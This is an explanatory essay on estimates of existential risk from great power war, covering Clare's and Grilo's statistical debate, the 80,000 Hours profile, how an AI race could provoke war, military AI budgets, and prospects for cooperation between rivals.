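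This argument shows that an extinction-level war is possible, but not that it is as likely as the 1% estimate requires. Even if wars have no maximum size, the exponent estimated from past wars may not apply to weapons that weren't used in them. A war that kills billions can also be much more likely than one that causes extinction. In forecasts that Clare and Martin cite, Metaculus users gave a 45% chance that more than 4 billion people would die if at least 1,000 nuclear weapons exploded, but only a 2% chance of extinction. Clare and Martin thought the 45% was too high, and few people had made forecasts.

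They also called for research connecting the spread of war sizes to the way wars escalate. Clauset and colleagues published some of this research in *Science Advances* in August 2026. Using yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008, they found that wars become large mainly by intensifying, rather than by starting large or lasting long. With each further year of fighting, there is about a 10% risk that the yearly toll doubles and a 1% risk that it rises tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, but the researchers found no such tendency in large wars between states. When such wars are simulated as always equally likely to intensify or subside, the results closely match the sizes of 95 wars since 1823.

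That provides a mechanism for the power law, at least up to the size of the world wars. But the evidence on escalation between states consists of only 97 yearly changes from 18 wars. The researchers therefore used the pattern of escalation from civil wars, except that they started each simulated war 20 times larger and let it escalate twice a year. None of this tests whether escalation would continue after most of the combatants were dead.

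### Grilo's refit

The commenter Vasco Grilo thought the power law was the main reason Clare's estimate was so high, and in December 2023 he tested other distributions. He divided the Correlates of War figures for soldiers killed each year from 1816 to 2014 by world population. He kept only the deadliest tenth of the years, since the question concerned extreme wars, and fitted 111 types of distribution to them. Assuming that soldiers make up half of all war deaths, he then calculated the annual chance under each distribution that war kills everyone. The median of the 100 best fits was 6.36 × 10^(−14) per year, or about 1 in 16 trillion. Clare's 0.95% over 77 years is about 1 in 8,000 per year.

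The power law was one of the 111 distributions, and it gave 0.0122% a year, almost exactly Clare's 0.0124%. Grilo's decision to study years rather than whole wars therefore can't explain the gap, but the choice of distribution and the method of combining the results can. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, argued that someone who doesn't know which distribution is right should use something close to the mean of the results. The mean of the same 100 fits is 0.132% a year, about ten times Clare's estimate. Grilo preferred the median because a few extreme results dominate the mean.

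About twenty years of data is too little to show which of these answers is right. More than 100 of the distributions fitted the data almost perfectly by Grilo's measure, yet their estimates of the yearly risk of extinction ran from zero to more than 1%. Aaron Clauset, who read a draft, warned that this measure is a poor test of fit for such data, and said the calculations "are fun, but they are not science". Grilo agreed that his result could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He offered it as a starting point to be adjusted for what is known about modern weapons, not as his final estimate.

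Clare, who by 2023 already thought the 1% too high, admitted that he should have allowed for other distributions but replied that Grilo had overcorrected. About a third of the data comes from before 1900, when a war across three or four continents could not have happened. Clare thought the Second World War was so large partly because technology and globalisation had changed what wars could do, and that they have changed it again since. He also distrusted any starting point so low that hardly any evidence could raise it to a reasonable level. Grilo answered that conflict deaths as a share of world population show no obvious trend over 600 years, and that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962.

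Grilo's most effective argument came later in the exchange. His fitted distributions gave a yearly risk as high as Clare's only when they also gave at least a 14.8% chance that a war killing a tenth of humanity in one year would kill everyone. Grilo considered that chance far too high. Clare didn't find it ludicrous, but he called the framing compelling and conceded that his own estimate might be about ten times too high, which would lower it to the 0.1% that the Samotsvety forecasters had given.

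## The revised account since 2023 and the growing part of AI

By the time of that exchange, Clare had already revised his account in a profile of great power war for 80,000 Hours, published in mid-2023. He posted a summary of it on the EA Forum on 7 July. The profile describes three routes to lasting harm instead of the 2022 model's five pathways. International tension can make other dangers worse even if nobody fights. A war can cause an existential catastrophe directly. A smaller war, perhaps on the scale of the Second World War, can reshape international institutions and the balance of power for a very long time.

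Clare also put the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about 30%, counting any conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. The profile converts his earlier figure of 45% by 2100 into 22% by 2050, but describes it as the chance of a major war like a third world war, so the two estimates can't be compared directly.

### The tension metre

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare explains how great power tension can raise existential risk without a war by asking readers to imagine a thermometer for international tension. This "tension metre" would have peaked during the Second World War, stayed high through much of the Cold War, and been fairly low after the Soviet Union fell. During the Cold War, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but kept developing them for decades,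 and accidental releases killed dozens of people.

The metre replaces the two options of Ord's button with a range of readings. Clare asks how much more worried we should be about the coming decades when the reading is high than when it is low, and answers only that the world is "quite a bit more dangerous" when it is high. Nobody has built such a metre. Three researchers proposed one in 1974, based on the gap between actual and predicted military spending, but Clare knew of no later work on it.

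### What the 0.05–2% contains

One of Clare's two estimates of the chance of an extinction-level war extends Braumoeller's power law over 50 wars in the next century, which gives 1.5%. Clare thought this too high, because a conventional war on that scale would be enormously hard to organise and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before everyone died. He also saw reasons for a higher figure, such as the omission of civilian deaths from the data, but gave them less weight. In the July summary he wrote that his 2022 estimate of about 1% had also been too high.

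Yet he had become more confident that a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. He now gave little weight to his and Martin's earlier speculation that such wars might be rarer than the statistics imply. His doubts were about whether billions of deaths would lead to extinction.

The second method adds up the risks from different weapons. 80,000 Hours had put the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next hundred years at about 0.01%, and Clare attributed perhaps half of that to major conflict. He guessed that biological weapons posed a similar risk, or a higher one. He then assumed the same figure for AI, for weapons nobody has foreseen and for conventional war:

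5 × 0.005% = 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000

This became the bottom of his range for the risk of an extinction-level war, and 1% was the top. He guessed that the risk from lasting changes to humanity's trajectory was about as large, so including it doubles both ends of the range.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level war | 0.025% | 1% |
| Lasting change of trajectory | 0.025% | 1% |
| Total this century | 0.05% | 2% |

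Only the nuclear part of the low figure rests on a separate estimate. The AI part is particularly hard to defend. Ord put the risk from misaligned AI at one in ten, which is 2,000 times 0.005%. His figure includes disasters in peacetime, but anyone who accepts both figures would have to believe that war contributes to almost none of these disasters.

The low figure is also far from the 2022 model, in which new weapons accounted for nearly all the risk. War added 1.1 percentage points through new weapons in the worked example, while biological weapons, AI and unforeseen weapons together add 0.015 points in the profile, about seventy times less. Clare doesn't reconcile the two estimates, and the width of his new range partly reflects the difference.

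Clare uses "trajectory" to mean the average value of the world over time. Before the Second World War, most of the world was autocratic. The Allied victory preceded a wave of democratisation, and the new international institutions reflected liberal values. An authoritarian alliance that won the next war could move the world away from democracy and liberal values, even without the complete lock-in of the 2022 model.

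The case for doubling the risk is thin. Clare reasons that a war killing 800 million people is about three times as likely as one killing 8 billion, but that its long-term effects are much less clear. If wars of that size were the only source of trajectory change, each would have to do a third as much lasting harm as extinction for the risks from trajectory change and extinction to be equal. That is a lot of harm for a war with more than 7 billion survivors, though smaller, more likely wars could also contribute. Clare also notes that the effects of the Second World War weren't all bad.

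The doubling also stretches the definition of existential catastrophe. The body of the profile gives 0.05–2% as the chance that a war seriously damages the long-term future, but the summary gives the same figure as the chance of an existential catastrophe. A permanently somewhat worse world would count as serious damage but not as an existential catastrophe, which requires a drastic loss.

The range again leaves out harm from lost cooperation. Clare says that it covers only catastrophes caused directly by war, and that a breakdown in coordination could, for example, make someone more likely to unintentionally deploy a catastrophically dangerous AI system.

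### Whether to work on conflict or on specific risks

In November 2022, Koehler asked how much existential risk from conflict would remain after counting AI, biological and nuclear risks, which had their own profiles at 80,000 Hours. Clare replied that the remainder was hard to separate. Better relations between the United States and China, for instance, would reduce the risk of conventional war and of war with any of these weapons.

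Koehler's remainder is the right figure for adding up a list of risks, because each catastrophe must be counted only once, but someone deciding whether to work on diplomacy needs the whole reduction in risk, whatever heading it falls under. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* supports the broader measure, calling technological competition between great powers a root driver of catastrophic risk. 80,000 Hours has since moved partly in this direction. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) made nuclear weapons part of the problem of great power conflict, though AI and pandemics remain separate.

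Against this leverage, Clare set a guess that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biotech catastrophe, by the same amount. The profile lists five risks that less conflict would reduce, from conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. If "the same amount" means the same proportion, the comparison is:

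benefit of work on conflict ÷ benefit of work on one risk = (sum of the risk that conflict adds to all five) ÷ (10 × that one risk)

In the most favourable case, the five risks are equal and conflict causes all of them. Work on conflict then does half as much good for the same effort (5 ÷ 10). If conflict causes only half of each risk, working on it does a quarter as much good. Unequal risks don't improve the case for working on conflict, because five risks can't add up to more than five times the largest, and a person can work on the largest instead. Five affected risks therefore can't outweigh a tenfold difference in difficulty if the specific risks are equally easy to reduce. Clare advised choosing a specific risk unless one would be at least two or three times more effective working on conflict, which fits the twofold difference in the favourable case.

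The tenfold figure is very rough, and Clare says he could easily be wrong. One of his reasons for it is that great power conflict is a more crowded field than AI risk. He estimated that about 13,000 people in American government, universities and think tanks worked on the most relevant issues, compared with about 400 working on existential risks from AI. 80,000 Hours now says that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing risks from AI. If the true number is close to 10,000, AI risk is no longer much less crowded than great power conflict, and this part of the argument has weakened.

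Clare's other reason is that people often can't tell which policies would help. Suppose nuclear weapons make a great power war x times deadlier but y times less likely:

expected deaths with nuclear weapons = expected deaths without them × x ÷ y

Clare finds it plausible that x and y are both around ten, in which case nobody can say whether deterrence saves lives on average. Existential risk makes this even harder to judge, because a rare war that humanity can't recover from is worse than several that it can recover from.

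### AI as a cause of war

In the 2023 summary, 80,000 Hours rated great power conflict as less pressing than its highest priorities, mainly because it was less neglected and harder to solve. The current profile ranks it "among the top problems we'll face as humanity develops advanced AI systems" and has a new section on how a race for AI could lead to war. 80,000 Hours doesn't say who wrote this section, so its arguments can't safely be attributed to Clare. A note to the section calls Joe Biden a former president, so at least that note was written in 2025 or later. By December 2025, when the page was titled *Great power war*, its summary already had the higher rating and the passages on AI.

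According to the profile, leaders may fear falling behind in AI for several reasons. A rival that automated most jobs could grow much faster and convert its wealth into military power. It could also use AI to design new weapons, automate its forces or find the other side's nuclear missiles, and it could win allies by sharing the technology. A state that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can, or take greater risks to catch up.

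The argument for attacking early is an example of what political scientists call a commitment problem. Suppose two equally strong states divide something worth 100 each decade, and lasting damage from a war would reduce what each gets by 10 a decade. One state expects AI to give its rival such a large lead that its own share will fall to 20 from the second decade on. If it fights now, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40 a decade. If it waits, it gets 50 in the first decade and 20 in each later one. Over two decades, it can expect a total of 80 from fighting and 70 from waiting. The rival would rather promise the state 40 a decade forever than fight, but nothing would force the rival to keep that promise once it had its lead.

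With these invented figures, attacking never pays off if war causes losses of 30 or more a decade. Losses from nuclear retaliation would normally far exceed what a state could gain, so the danger depends heavily on whether AI could prevent retaliation. Some theorists think it could, by locating all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling its command networks or improving missile defences. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani disagree in 80,000 Hours' *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*. But the fear of losing the ability to retaliate can itself do harm. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that this fear leads countries such as China to build more nuclear weapons, even if tracking every missile and submarine is technically difficult.

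AI could also make a war harder to stop once it starts. Scharre compares future combat to high-speed share trading, in which programs react faster than people can and have caused sudden crashes. War has no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to suspend trading. Scharre also recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a warning of five American missiles, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. An AI system might not make the same judgement, since there are no real nuclear exchanges to train it on.

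These arguments describe how rivalry speeds up AI development and faster development deepens rivalry, one of the feedback loops that academics found missing from the 2022 model. But the profile still gives the same estimate of 0.05–2%, including 0.005% for AI at the low end, and the same guess that conflict is ten times harder to reduce. The higher rating therefore rests on a judgement about AI that the estimate doesn't yet include.

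### Is there an arms race?

In 2022 Clare defined an arms race as rapid, simultaneous increases in military spending and production by rival states. Military AI didn't meet this definition. The United States had spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its defence budget, and the great powers' military budgets were fairly low and stable as a share of their economies.

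Recent American plans are much larger. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and military supply in contested areas (DefenseScoop, 2026). That is 3.6% of a $1.5 trillion request. Most of the drone money was for one office, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). These figures can't be compared directly with the $5 billion, because they include drones and supplies as well as AI, and a drone may have a human pilot.

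A budget request also doesn't guarantee spending, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the office's funding depended on reconciliation, a special procedure outside the yearly defence bill. McDougall (2026) reported in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget* that by August, lawmakers supported some of the administration's spending ambitions but disputed how the Pentagon would use the money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed extra regular funding for several areas, including drones, and warned against relying on one-time funding. The committee called its overall recommendation the largest annual investment of its kind in real terms, but put the defence budget at 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

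Clare's description of military budgets as low by historical standards therefore still holds for the United States. His claim that military AI is a small budget item looks weaker, and would look weaker still if Congress approved the full request. Even then, only one side would have rapidly increased its spending, while his definition requires rivals to do so together.

Experts disagree partly because they mean different things by a race. Scharre, whose earlier work was the source of Clare's 2020 figure, still rejected the idea of a spending race in October 2025, six months before the Pentagon's request. He put AI at about 1% of the American defence budget and thought the real competition was over which armed forces could learn to use it well. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) describes a military AI race in which faster decisions by one side push others to develop similar systems to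 keep up.

Scharre fears much the same thing, which he calls an arms race in speed. Commanders who would prefer to keep people in control may hand decisions to machines because their enemies have done so, though he expects the shift to take decades. Spending is a poor measure of this danger, since software that removes a human decision may cost little.

### Cooperation between rivals

Some clear examples support Clare's other claim from 2022, that tension hampers cooperation. That year China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at American actions over Taiwan. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's delegation reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the treaty on biological weapons. In 80,000 Hours' *What the war in Ukraine shows us about catastrophic risks*, Clare wrote in mid-2023 that it was hard to imagine the great powers cooperating meaningfully on pandemics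 or advanced AI.

Tension can also give rivals a reason to cooperate. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, partly thanks to research by the economist Thomas Schelling. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which unofficial meetings between experts from both countries had helped prepare. More recently, the United States and China have made initial agreements to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Scharre wants the other permanent members of the UN Security Council to join, and wants control defined more clearly. These agreements cover narrow dangers that threaten both sides, so they are weak evidence that rivals could agree to limit AI development, from which each hopes to gain an advantage.

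Some obstacles to cooperation on AI have little to do with hostility and would remain even if relations were calmer. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that China can refuse military talks to show its anger, but also that governments hardly agree on what human-level AI would be, whether it is coming soon or whether it poses major risks.

A shared account of the evidence, such as the International AI Safety Report 2026, might help. Clare was a lead writer of the report, and its advisory panel includes experts nominated by many governments. The report reviews research and commits no government to act, so supporting it is a much weaker form of cooperation than signing a treaty.
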